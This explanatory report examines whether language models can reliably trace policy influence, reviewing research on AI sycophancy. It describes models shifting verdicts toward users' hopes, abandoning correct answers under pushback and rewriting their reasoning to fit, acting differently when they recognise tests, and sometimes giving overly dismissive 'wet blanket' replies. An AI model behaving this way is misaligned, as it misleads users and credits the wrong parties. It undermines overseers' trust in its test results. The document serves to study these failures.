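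How well political pressure works is less clear. *Policy Influence* reports that coalitions did better when they brought in more members of Congress, although this may be partly because legislators prefer to join a side that looks likely to win. In *Why Comment?*, Kinnard (2026) found that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was no more responsive to committee chairs and majority-party members than to other legislators who commented on its rules. It was more responsive to better comments. However, Kinnard measured responsiveness by whether the final rule cited the comment, and a rule can cite a comment without changing in response to it.

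These routes complicate even a justified claim of influence. If the charity's director met the minister twice and also sent a 40-page submission, the charity may well have changed the final text without the submission having any effect. That difference might not matter to its funder, but it should matter a good deal to anyone deciding whether the next submission is worth three months of staff time.

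### How political scientists measure influence

Political scientists faced this problem long before language models. *Policy Influence* distinguishes lobbying success, where a group gets the result it wanted, from influence, where the group caused that result. The study quotes the political scientist Rachel Potter, who calls detecting influence a "notoriously elusive exercise" because nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. Researchers have three main ways around this.

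One method is process tracing, in which the researcher reconstructs a decision step by step from drafts, minutes, letters and interviews, looking for evidence that one explanation predicts and the others do not. The check on the 36 days was a small example. It worked because the dates were public and one of them disproved the claim. The method is slow, covers one decision at a time, and is limited by what the records contain. For example, nothing in the proposal or the final rule explains why the FAA moved the limits into the regulatory text. A researcher can also stop too early, at the first document that fits a favoured explanation.

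Asking the participants is quicker. *Policy Influence* describes surveys in which lobbying organisations rated coalition-building and mobilising large numbers of people among their most effective tactics. The study's own analysis of outcomes found little evidence that mass campaigns directly improved a coalition's chances. Both findings could be right, because groups may launch campaigns when they expect to lose, which would hide a real effect. But lobbyists may also overrate their tactics, because they have members and clients to satisfy and see their own efforts much more clearly than anyone else's. They have the same stake as a user who asks a chatbot about the influence of their own submission.

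Officials also have a stake in what they say influenced them. They are legally expected to decide on evidence and argument, so they have a reason to credit a technical comment and play down a call from a senator. After several mass campaigns, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau wrote that it had to base its decisions on the facts and the law in the record.

In the remaining method, researchers record what each group wanted and check whether the group got it. *Policy Influence* hand-coded a random sample of rules for whether each coalition had achieved its goal. This approach suits large samples and does not rely on anyone's memory, but it measures success rather than influence. It counts a win for a group that asked for what the agency was going to do anyway, and a loss for a group that talked the agency out of something much worse but still dislikes the result.

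The difficulty of the request matters too. *When Will They Listen?*, a study from the Mercatus Center, examined rules with a large economic impact and found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. Requests to clarify the language succeeded more than half the time, while substantive requests succeeded significantly less often. A charity could improve its score by asking for clearer definitions and dropping its more ambitious recommendations.

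A language model comparing two files is doing a cheap version of this last method, and it inherits the same weakness.

### When the text is strong evidence

Texts can provide evidence of influence. The draft of Japan's environmental plan lacked the point about deer that now appears in the plan. A comment made that point, and the ministry linked the comment to the added sentence in writing. Someone else may have raised deer as well, but the comment is a much better explanation than coincidence.

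Rare wording helps show influence, provided that it originated with the submitter. In the DOCKET case of the Bombardier service bulletin, two people are unlikely to have written the same long reference number by chance. But the number is Bombardier's, so anyone who knew the aircraft could have supplied it, including the FAA's own engineers. The match is good evidence that both texts refer to the same repair instructions, but much weaker evidence that the agency learned of them from the comment.

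Drafters often cite comments without acting on them. Fan and Yao describe a study by Alexander Love, *Hearing, not heeding* (2026), which tracked changes to binding text in 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. Roughly two-thirds of the comment citations came with no responsive change to the rule. An organisation named in a preamble therefore has proof that somebody read its submission, but the submission probably didn't change the rule. *When Will They Listen?* similarly found that comments on a rule's legal foundation drew much more detailed replies than other comments but rarely led to a change in policy.

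If an agency writes, "We added this exception in response to the housing charity," and the exception appears nowhere in the draft, its preamble or its supporting papers, that is about the best public evidence of influence available. Agencies can flatter, but they have little reason to credit one particular commenter falsely, and a rival who had asked for the opposite could challenge them. This evidence still cannot rule out the influence of an unrecorded meeting.

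### From a match to a probability

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much a reported match should change someone's mind. It is simplest with odds:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{match reported} \mid \text{influence})}{P(\text{match reported} \mid \text{no influence})}$$

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. If a match is just as likely with influence as without it, the ratio is 1 and the match is no evidence for or against influence.

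Suppose that 5% of submissions like the charity's influence the final text, and that a model reports a match for 80% of those and for 20% of the others. These figures are invented, but they are not unreasonable, since many true matches have another explanation. The likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4. Before a match is reported, the odds of influence are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. A reported match multiplies those odds by 4, which makes them 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%.

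Counting cases gives the same result. Out of 1,000 submissions, 50 had influence and 950 did not. The model reports matches for 40 of the 50 and 190 of the 950, so 40 of its 230 reported matches reflect influence.

Suppose the director's remark leads the model to report matches for 40% of the submissions that had no influence. False matches rise from 190 to 380, the likelihood ratio falls to 2, and the probability that a reported match reflects real influence drops to about 10%, although the list the director sees is worded just as confidently as before.

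The starting probability matters even more:

| Probability before | After a match, 20% false rate | After a match, 40% false rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 1% |
| 5% | 17% | 10% |
| 30% | 63% | 46% |

The top row fits an organisation that was one of 200 making the same request, even if we generously assume that one of them was decisive. The bottom row might fit the only expert body to comment on a technical rule. A user who forgets the starting point will tend to read all three rows as "the model found our recommendation, so they used it".

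A report of no match is more informative. Starting from 5%, it lowers the probability of influence to about 1.3% for the neutral question and 1.7% for the hopeful one. It would be less informative if the submission asked for a deletion, since a successful request might leave no text to match.

Further evidence multiplies the odds again, as long as it is independent of the match. If drafters publicly credit a submission for a change in half of the cases where it had influence and in 2% of the cases where it did not, the likelihood ratio is 25. Finding such a credit would raise the charity's 17% to 84%, and the 10% from the hopeful question to 72%. But if the model had already read the credit in the preamble and reported the match because of it, multiplying by 25 would count the same evidence twice.

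Nobody knows the true values for a given model and type of document. The false rate is the easiest to estimate. Researchers can give the model placebo submissions, which cannot have influenced the text, and count how many it reports as matches.

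## Whether a user's stated hope changes the verdict

The calculation above assumed that the director's remark raises the rate of false matches from 20% to 40%. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests this by giving a model the same submission and final text while varying what the user stands to gain from a yes. It is therefore unknown whether a user's stake affects influence tracing, or by how much.

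The closest evidence comes from studies in which models gave feedback on poems, answered quiz questions, compared business plans or checked text for safety. Researchers kept the material the same and changed only a cue, which was a sentence about the user, the source or the consequences. The models' answers often shifted in the direction the cue suggested, but the size of the shift varied widely, and the cue that researchers called a "stake" had one of the weakest effects.

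### Beliefs, work and interests

Agreeing with a user is not always sycophantic, because the user may be right. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose three conditions, all of which an answer must meet to count:

1. The user gives a cue, such as a belief, a preference or a view of themselves.
2. The model's answer shifts towards the cue.
3. The shift costs accuracy, independent reasoning or a correction that the user needed.

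Their test for the third condition is whether a knowledgeable, honest and objective adviser would have given a materially different answer. If the director's remark lengthens the list from 12 links to 18, the first two conditions hold. The third holds only if such an adviser would have left out some of the extra six. If the model compliments the charity on its hard work but still reports the same 12 links, the compliment is only politeness.

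The director's message can invite three kinds of favour at once. Suppose it reads: "We spent three months on this, I'm sure the ministry used it, and our funder wants to see results." The model could agree with the director's belief by reporting a match, praise the work by calling the submission persuasive, or serve the charity's interest by counting a doubtful match that would please the funder. These favours can require different verdicts. A director who writes "I doubt they used it, but our grant depends on it" expects a no but would benefit from a yes.

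Researchers have studied the first kind far more than the others. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers, of which 44 covered open agreement with a user's false but checkable claim and 12 covered open praise of the user's work or abilities. Its classification also covers opinions and emotions, but not what the user stands to gain.

A good score on one kind of sycophancy is weak evidence of a good score on another. Ye and colleagues note that Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model in a benchmark that tested whether models give in to factual rebuttals, and the least sycophantic in one based on personal advice. They also cite evidence that models represent agreement and praise separately, so researchers can increase one without increasing the other.

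Counting matches would miss some of this behaviour. A model could find the same 12 links for everyone but tell the director that the rule "adopted" a point and tell an indifferent reader that it "echoes" one. Finding out whether the director would take the two words differently requires studying people. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues criticise sycophancy research for not evaluating human perception.

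### How training can reward agreement

The usual explanation for sycophancy starts with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that works roughly like this:

1. People compare two answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer.
2. A second model, called a preference model, learns to predict their choices and gives any answer a score.
3. The company trains the chat model to write answers that score highly.

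If people tend to choose answers that agree with them, the preference model will give agreement a higher score. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this tendency in 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset that the AI company Anthropic had collected. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views, then estimated how much each feature contributed to people's choices:

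$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal, and $\alpha_i$ is the feature's weight. With all weights at zero, the choice is 50–50. A weight of 0.24 raises A's chance to 56%, about the largest effect of any single feature. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthful answers were also more likely to be preferred.

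Training can magnify even a six-point preference for agreement. Suppose two answers are equally good, but only one agrees with the user, and people choose that one 56% of the time. The preference model then gives it a slightly higher score, and a training method that always favours the higher score will favour agreement every time. Real answers differ in many ways at once, which weakens the effect. When Sharma and colleagues selected answers more and more strongly for their preference scores, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

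*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a newer paper from Meta, suggests that human preferences play an even smaller role. It distinguishes deserved from undeserved agreement with the user's claim. In the same Anthropic collection, the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes between models, and only 1.5 points in a dataset designed to capture diverse values across five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was right.

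The exceptions depended on who was choosing between the answers. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while the international annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable one. So a company can reduce the pressure on a model to agree by changing whom it asks to compare answers and how it asks them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that even data that rewards agreement with correct users could teach a model to agree more broadly.

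AI graders can introduce the same problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with grading instructions that emphasised values such as supportiveness and social harmony. After 1,000 training steps, its rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher than with instructions that suppressed those values. The team chose these values because they seemed likely to cause problems, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

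Language models may learn to agree with users without being directly rewarded for it. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which sycophancy arises because users are less likely to check answers that confirm what they already think. The charity's director fits this description, having more reason to complain about a missed match than a false one. A company that learns about errors from such users would therefore hear mostly about missed matches.

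### Feedback on a text the user wrote

Sharma and colleagues also ran an early experiment that resembles the director's situation. They asked five AI assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to comment on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems. They asked first with no hint of a preference, then again with an added sentence saying that the user liked the text, disliked it, had written it or had not written it. GPT-4 judged whether each new set of comments was more positive than the first.

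The comments were often more positive when the user liked or had written the text, and more negative when the user disliked it. The text was the same each time, so the added sentence accounts for the difference, apart from ordinary variation between runs.

The experiment resembles influence tracing in one way, because "I wrote this argument" is almost exactly what the director tells the model. But the assistants were judging quality, which leaves a lot of room for tact. A reviewer can truthfully mention a poem's strengths to its author and its weaknesses to a critic. Tact shouldn't change the answer to a factual question, such as whether a rule contains a deposit cap that the draft lacked. The assistants are also several generations old.

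In another test, Sharma and colleagues took 15 famous poems that each assistant could correctly attribute, then asked for an analysis while naming the wrong poet. The assistants frequently repeated the mistake without correcting it, for example by discussing John Donne's "Song" as Sylvia Plath's when the user credited it to her.

A user who asks "Where did the final text use our submission?" makes a similar assumption about where a text came from. Nobody had asked the assistants about the poem's authorship, so a correction would have been an interruption, whereas the director is asking about the attribution itself. But because the director's question presupposes that the rule used the submission, a model can answer it without considering whether it did.

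Models seem especially likely to accept such assumptions. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, compared eight models with people on 3,027 requests for personal advice. The models accepted the request's premise 90% of the time, and the people 60%. In one example, a longboarder who had nearly been hit by a car asked how to become more fearless. A human adviser pointed out that some fear was useful, while GPT-4o offered strategies for overcoming it. If models do the same with documents, it would be safer to ask "Did the final text use this submission, and if so, where?", because that question doesn't assume the submission was used.

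### Twenty-one ways to state an opinion

The most detailed evidence on wording comes from Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*. They asked 14 models 42,608 factual questions with short, checkable answers, mostly from trivia and school-science collections. The models all had open weights and ranged from a very small version of Meta's Llama 3 to the much larger Llama 4 Maverick. Each model answered every question first without a suggestion from the user, then with a correct suggestion, then with an incorrect one.

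The team phrased these suggestions in 21 ways, grouped into eight dimensions. Some versions changed how sure the user was, some changed who held the opinion, and some changed what depended on the answer. For each dimension, the team measured the difference in accuracy between the most and least helpful versions:

| Dimension | Contrasting versions | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stake | "Your response will be used for a very important project" or "I'm just curious about it" | At most 0.04 between versions |
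| Consequence | "I already submitted my response but wanted to confirm" or "I'm still exploring answer options" | At most 0.04 between versions |
| Social pressure | "Do not let me down with a wrong answer" or a note that accuracy isn't essential | At most 0.02 between versions |
| Expertise | The user is an expert in the area, in another area, or not an expert | At most 0.02 between versions |
| Unity | The opinion belongs to the user and the model together ("we think") or to the user alone | Shared and wrong: 0.29 below the question alone |

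Accuracy fell most when the user presented a false opinion as shared. It was about 0.57 when the models answered alone and 0.28 when the user wrote that "we" thought the answer was something false and asked what "we" thought. The next most damaging version, a wrong answer attributed to an unnamed expert, lowered accuracy by 0.16. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the shared wording may change the task, since a model could read it as a request to continue a scenario in which it already holds the opinion. They found that the models' responses also depended on how confidently the user stated an opinion.

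The stake result is the best available evidence against a large effect, but it covers a different kind of stake. Someone with an important project needs the right answer, whatever it is, whereas the director gains only from a yes. The consequence wording, which made very little difference to the verdict, is closer to the director's case because a person who has already submitted an answer presumably hopes it was right.

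Every stake and consequence prompt also contained the user's opinion, so the difference of 0.04 shows only that raising the stakes barely changed how far models followed that opinion. It doesn't show what a stake does alone, for example when the director mentions the funder but never claims that the ministry used the submission. Seo and colleagues write that nobody had previously studied stake and consequence as features of a prompt.

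They also measured how often a wrong suggestion spoiled an answer that a model would otherwise have got right:

$$\text{sycophancy rate} = \frac{\text{right alone, wrong with the suggestion}}{\text{all right alone}}$$

The rate averaged 19.5% across topics and models, while a correct suggestion fixed 52.8% of the answers that had been wrong. Rough arithmetic from these averages suggests that users' guesses would improve overall accuracy if more than about a quarter of them were right, so listening to the user is a sensible policy for trivia.

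Trusting the user's guess is a poor policy for influence tracing, where the user's hope has little connection with the facts. If 5% of submissions had influence and every sender suggested "yes", the suggestion would be right one time in twenty. A model that had learned to trust users' guesses on ordinary questions, where doing so is reasonable, would make mistakes here.

Wrong suggestions also did more damage on harder questions. They turned 43% of right answers wrong on geography questions that none of three reference models could answer, compared with 11% on questions that all three could answer. Since models are swayed less when they can answer a question reliably, a user's hope would probably distort verdicts on doubtful matches more than on obvious ones. An obvious match might be an exact phrase that appears in both files but not in the draft, and a doubtful one might be a provision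 that deals with a similar concern in different words.

Models were easier to sway on some questions because the wrong suggestion was nearly right. When asked what sort of creature a water moccasin is, models often switched if the user proposed a label broader or narrower than the expected answer, such as "reptile" instead of "snake". On average, wrong suggestions turned 84% of responses to this question from right to wrong. The phrase "used my submission" has the same weakness, because a model can tell the director yes by adopting a weaker meaning of "used" without saying anything plainly false.

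The trivia test also differs from document comparison in ways that could make models either more or less easily swayed. The models answered from memory in a word or phrase, and the prompt ruled out any reasoning. A model comparing documents can check a suggestion against the text, which should help. But two 40-page documents contain hundreds of passages that could be used to build a plausible case, whereas a quiz question has one right answer. Larger models resisted wrong suggestions better than small ones, although most of the improvement came between 1 billion and 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model.

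### When the user's gain is someone else's loss

Organisations often compete for credit when a rule changes. If the ministry took a deposit cap from the charity, a rival tenants' group can't claim to have supplied it. Favouring the user therefore flatters them and also takes credit from someone who isn't in the conversation.

Cheng and colleagues examined conflicts with that structure on the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They took 2,000 posts in which the top comment blamed the poster and 2,000 in which it did not. The eight models they tested cleared the poster in an average of 42% of the cases where the top comment had blamed them, ranging from 18% to 65% by model. For example, GPT-4o decided that a person who had left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree because the park had no bins was not at fault, and praised their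 intention to clean up.

These figures show leniency, but they can't establish that the models were lenient because the blamed person was the user, since a model that is lenient to everyone would produce the same result. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could present the same dispute from the other side and check whether the verdict changes. For influence tracing, the charity and the tenants' group could each ask about the same provision, to check whether the model credits whichever group is asking. The dispute posts also require moral judgement, and a top Reddit comment is a weaker standard of truth than a docket.

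A model can favour one party even when neither is the user. *DRAssist* (2025), a study of AI assistance in dispute resolution, tested models on internet domain name cases. All the models were biased towards predicting that the complainant had the stronger case. The submission in an influence request resembles a complaint in that it contains the claims the model examines. A model might therefore lean towards finding a match whatever the user's stake.

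Taking an outside view may reduce the bias. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), models judged whether a reply would persuade someone who had posted an opinion online. They were harder to persuade when judging as observers than when playing the poster, and their judgements were generally closer to people's. One exception was reply length, where the observer's view moved the models further from the human pattern. The director isn't asking the model to play a part, but could still describe the submission as coming from "an organisation" instead of "us".

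### Source labels and famous backers

A model may also judge a text by who supposedly wrote it. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and a Mistral model on political statements, including some about the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. The models rated how much they agreed with each statement, sometimes without a source and sometimes with one, such as "a person from China". All four models agreed less with the same statements when they were attributed to a person from China.

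The experiment shows only that a label can affect how a model reads a text, because agreeing with a statement is different from finding it in a rule. In a consultation, the label might be the letterhead. A model could more readily believe that a ministry copied a famous research institute than that it copied a tenant, even if both had sent the same paragraph. That guess might be right more often than not, since institutes employ people to talk to ministries, but it would be based on the sender's reputation rather than on the submission and the rule.

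People have the same weakness. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which readers rated otherwise identical articles as less competent and trustworthy when a label attributed them to a machine. Anyone who has people check a model's matches should therefore hide the sender's name from them too.

Endorsements measurably affect judgements that resemble labelling. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked a model which of two business plans was more likely to succeed. They added a sentence saying that Peter Thiel, Elon Musk or Saeid Kazemi backed the plan. Kazemi, a co-author of the study, served as the unknown name. Thiel's endorsement shifted the model's choice by 12.7 percentage points compared with Kazemi's, and Musk's shifted it by 13.2.

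The task resembles annotation, with two fixed texts and a forced choice, so it is closer to influence tracing than a poetry review is. Unlike a user's hope, an endorsement could be weak evidence that a plan will succeed, since investors choose what to back. But the experiment used only one pair of business plans, and the 20 repetitions for each name show only how much the answers varied for that pair. With another pair, the famous names might have had more influence or none.

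Assigning the model a role had a similar effect. Its answer moved by 15.8 points when it judged as the startup's founder instead of as an investor. The role probably changed how the model interpreted "succeed". Self-interest is an unlikely explanation because both plans in the prompt belonged to the same startup, so a founder had no obvious reason to prefer one.

In the same experiments, restructuring the clauses of the question, with no intended change in meaning, produced differences of 8 to 28 points from other phrasings. Most of these differences are at least as large as the endorsement effect. If a model reports 12 links for a neutral prompt and 18 for a hopeful one, the difference could come from the user's stake or from the wording, and one prompt of each kind isn't enough to tell which.

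The order of the texts might also matter. Camuffo and colleagues review evidence that models favour options in certain positions. When they compared six models on the same pair of plans, one chose plan A every time, while another chose plan B 85% of the time. A consistent preference for A could reflect the plan's merits or its position. A user who uploads the charity's submission before the rival group's may therefore get a different winner than if they had reversed the order.

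### Telling a judge what depends on its verdict

The director might mention that the charity will lose its grant or close a programme if the answer is no. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested something similar with models that judged whether 1,520 responses from AI systems were safe. They showed the judges each response four times, once without mentioning consequences. The other three times, they added a sentence to the instructions with a different consequence for the tested system: retraining if it scored low, permanent shutdown if it scored low, or deployment to millions of users if it scored high.

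Three models acted as judges and gave 18,240 verdicts. They were generally more lenient when told that their verdicts had consequences. The largest shift came from a version of DeepSeek-R1 on one set of subtly harmful responses. It labelled 33.1% of them unsafe when no consequences were mentioned and 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to wide release, a drop of 9.8 percentage points. The researchers had expected that warning to make it stricter.

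Part of that drop could be noise, since this judge ran with some randomness in its answers. But the other two judges had their randomness set to zero, and their rates on the same responses still fell by 4.0 to 7.3 points. The cue again affected ambiguous responses more than openly harmful ones, where the changes were less consistent, ranging from a fall of 5.3 points to a rise of 2.7.

More lenient verdicts were not always less accurate. The judges had wrongly labelled about one in ten safe responses as unsafe, and mentioning consequences usually reduced that error too. The judges seem to have begun to require more evidence before calling a response unsafe. A director's plea could have the opposite effect, leading a model to require less evidence before calling something a match. The extra matches could then include real ones as well as false ones.

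DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. Gupta and colleagues searched 4,560 of these texts for words connected with the consequences and found none. A keyword search can miss indirect references, but the complete absence of matches suggests that the director couldn't discover a stake effect by reading the model's reasoning. Comparing its verdicts with and without the remark would be more reliable.

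Of all the experiments on cues, this one has the design that best fits influence tracing, with a judge applying a fixed set of labels to a fixed text plus one added sentence. The main difference is that the consequences fell on another AI system, not on the person who asked. The judges also had no sign of which verdict that person wanted. Models might be more protective of a user than of another AI system, or their training might have made them wary of users who plead.

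### What newer models do

Many of these results come from older or smaller models, and AI companies have since worked hard to reduce sycophancy. OpenAI reported "significant advances" in minimising it when it introduced GPT-5 in 2025. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 with a system card, the company's own account of the model's abilities and test results, which described sycophancy as "markedly improved" compared with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

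Independent tests were less favorable to GPT-5, and Ye and colleagues reported that it was still substantially sycophantic on Cheng and colleagues' benchmark of personal advice. Both assessments may be correct, because a company can stop a model from endorsing false claims without stopping it from accepting a user's version of a quarrel. An influence request includes both a claim the model can check and a story about the user's hard work and deserved reward.

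A newer difficulty with company tests is that models can often tell when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's analysis found that in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 36% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. This doesn't mean that Mythos 5.2 concealed any sycophancy, but cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell how far to adjust the scores.

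OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions more generally that seeing no failures in alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. Influence tracing is one of the untested settings. A model that firmly corrects a user about the capital of France might still agree too readily that paragraph 14 "reflects" recommendation 9.

The most recent broad test suggests that a user's stake could also influence a model through text that comes before the request. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages, each meant to tempt a model into agreeing with a particular invented person, and gave them to 14 models. Placing a profile of that person just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. A previous conversation with a different person also raised the rate, while a long impersonal analytical text lowered it slightly.

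The automatic grader disagreed with most human raters on 8% of a sample, which is about as large as the effect. But errors that occur equally often with and without a profile would cancel out, so the increase is probably real. Though modest, it matters because many chat assistants remember earlier conversations. If the director discussed the charity's funding last month, the assistant may still have access to that information when the director asks a carefully neutral question today. Turning off the memory, or using an account never used for the charity's work, prevents this.

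These experiments on cues all measure one reply to one request. But a director who dislikes the first answer can push back over several turns. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) compares this situation with side-by-side judging.

Suppressing sycophancy has drawbacks. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes an intervention inside a model that significantly reduced its tendency to adopt users' false claims but also made it less responsive to corrections from reliable sources, apparently because both depend on a shared mechanism for taking in new information. That would be a serious problem in a tracing task. If the director quotes a passage from the preamble that credits the charity by name, the model should change its answer.

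Models can also become too discouraging. Along with the improvement in Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic noted a slight increase in "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively dismissive, discouraging or moralising. Such a model might count the director's enthusiasm against a match and reject a real one that it would have reported to someone with no stake. The charity's list would then be shorter than the neutral one without being more accurate.

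## Repeated questions, one-sided searches and selective reporting

A model could treat every user alike and still give the charity's director more matches than a reader with no stake would get. The director decides which answers to dispute, what the model should look for, and which result to show the funder. Any of these decisions can add false matches.

### Disputing a "no"

Suppose the model concludes that the rule did not adopt recommendation 9, and the director replies with a paragraph arguing that it did. Ideally, the model would give that argument the same weight wherever it came from. *Challenging the Evaluator*, by Kim and Khashabi, tested this on eight models, using multiple-choice questions on which the tested model and another model disagreed. The tested model was given the other's answer and reasoning either as a user's reply to the answer it had just given, or alongside that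 answer with a request to pick the more accurate of the two.

The models adopted the rival answer 56.1% of the time when it came as a reply in a conversation and 43.6% of the time when they compared the two answers together. When their first answer was right, they abandoned it in about 45% of the conversations and 31% of the comparisons. Only GPT-4o-mini showed the opposite pattern.

Longer arguments were more persuasive to the models, even when they led to a wrong answer. A reply that contained only the rival answer won 24.1% of the time. Adding half the reasoning raised this to 43.3%, and adding all of it gave the 56.1%. After three months' work on the submission, the director could easily write a detailed case for almost any match.

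The director may not even need to give an argument. The reply "The answer should be C", with no reasons, changed the models' answers 84.5% of the time and made them give up 75.7% of their right answers. The models seldom apologised when they changed their answers. Kim and Khashabi found that the models distorted or discarded their earlier reasoning to fit the user's answer. The director might therefore receive a fluent new explanation of how the rule adopted recommendation 9, with little sign that the idea came from the director.

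*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes conversations in which a model's written reasoning stayed correct through eight turns of pressure while its final answer changed to a wrong one. If a chatbot displays its reasoning, the director should check that the reasoning supports the verdict.

Newer models differ widely in how often pushback changes their answers. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. They replayed the same conversation with and without one line of pushback, to subtract the changes that would have happened anyway. On 240 short moral scenarios, GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often when it met a fairly confident contrary opinion than when it met no pushback. The difference was 25.5 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and close to zero for Claude Opus 5.

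As in the single-request experiments, pushback swayed models most in unclear cases. The effect was about 40 points larger on scenarios where a model had already been giving mixed answers than on those where it always gave the same one. Doubtful matches are also the ones a director is most likely to argue about. For GPT-5-mini, the effect fell from 38.1 points to 4.7 when the user questioned its answer without asserting the opposite.

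A model that changes its answer may be correcting a mistake. When Huang and Zhang switched to arithmetic, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often responded to pushback by redoing the calculation, and usually ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones when the user asserted the opposite.

In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) found that small models correct themselves much more often when they have space to reason. Lee followed each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When Qwen3-4B could write a long reply, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones, so its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. When its replies were cut off after 96 tokens, or roughly 70 words, it corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers and its accuracy did not improve.

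Whether a challenge helps depends on how many of the first answers were right. If $c$ is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and $k$ the share of right answers that it abandons, a challenge raises accuracy only when the share of right first answers is below

$$a^{*} = \frac{c}{c+k}$$

For Qwen3-4B with long replies, this is 43.2/(43.2 + 13.6), or 76%.

The charity's director would be well above that limit. In the earlier example, the model rejected 28 of the 40 recommendations, and 26 of those rejections (93%) were right. If the director disputed all 28 and the model responded at Qwen3-4B's rates, it would recover about one of the two real matches it had missed and add three or four false ones. The list would grow from 12 matches to about 16, and its precision would fall from 67% to 54%.

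The rates come from quiz questions, so the exact figures are only illustrative. But the list would grow even if the model had no tendency to favor the answer the director wants, because the director disputes only the rejections. The director has no reason to dispute the 12 reported matches, but doing so in the same way would remove about three of them, more often false ones than real ones.

Telling the model not to change an answer without a reason may not help. When Lee gave Qwen3-4B this instruction, it made no measurable difference with short replies. Kim and Khashabi suggest starting a new session and presenting the disagreement as something to evaluate. The director could describe both readings of the provision, without saying who holds which, and ask which one the documents support better.

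### Searching only for support

A director who tells a model to "find where they used my submission" is asking for evidence on only one side of the question. The model can follow that instruction perfectly, report only real similarities, and still mislead the director, because it wasn't told to look for evidence against a match.

Models also tend to search this way without encouragement. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., 2026) adapted an experiment that the psychologist Wason ran in 1960. Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Someone who suspected "even numbers that go up by two" might try 8-10-12 and 20-22-24, and hear "yes" both times. The real rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Trying 1-2-3 would have exposed the mistake, because it breaks the suspected rule but still gets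 a "yes". Preferring tests that fit one's current belief is a form of confirmation bias.

The researchers gave similar puzzles to eleven models, counting the reasoning and non-reasoning modes of the same model separately. Each model played 80 games of up to 45 rounds, stating a guess and proposing a test in every round. The researchers divided the number of tests that didn't fit the model's current guess by the number that did. With ordinary instructions, this ratio ranged from 0.14 to 0.72 across the models. At 0.14, a model runs about seven tests that fit its guess for each one that, like 1-2-3, doesn't. Success rates ranged from 6% to 73%, and models with higher ratios tended to find the rule more often.

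Switching on a model's reasoning mode improved its success rate but did not raise the ratio, so a stronger model may still search one-sidedly. Instructions borrowed from psychology worked better:

- "Think in opposites" told the model to pick a property of its last example and construct a new one with the opposite property.
- "Dual goal" gave the model two rules to find, one for the numbers that fitted and one for those that did not.

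These instructions raised average success from 42% to 56% among the six models that reasoned before answering, but results were mixed for the other five. Jhaveri and colleagues also trained models on games played under the "opposites" instruction, so that they would search that way unprompted. The training carried over to a puzzle about which objects switch on a machine. It also helped a small model recover from mistakes in competition mathematics, raising the share of one set of problems it solved within five retries from 33% to 60%. A larger model showed no clear gain in mathematics.

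Looking for confirmation can sometimes expose a wrong guess. If the hidden rule is narrower than the guess, an example that fits the guess can get a "no". A search for matches could likewise find none and count against the director's belief. But a submission and a final text on the same subject will nearly always resemble each other somewhere, whether or not the drafters read the submission, so the director's belief will nearly always pass this test even if it is false.

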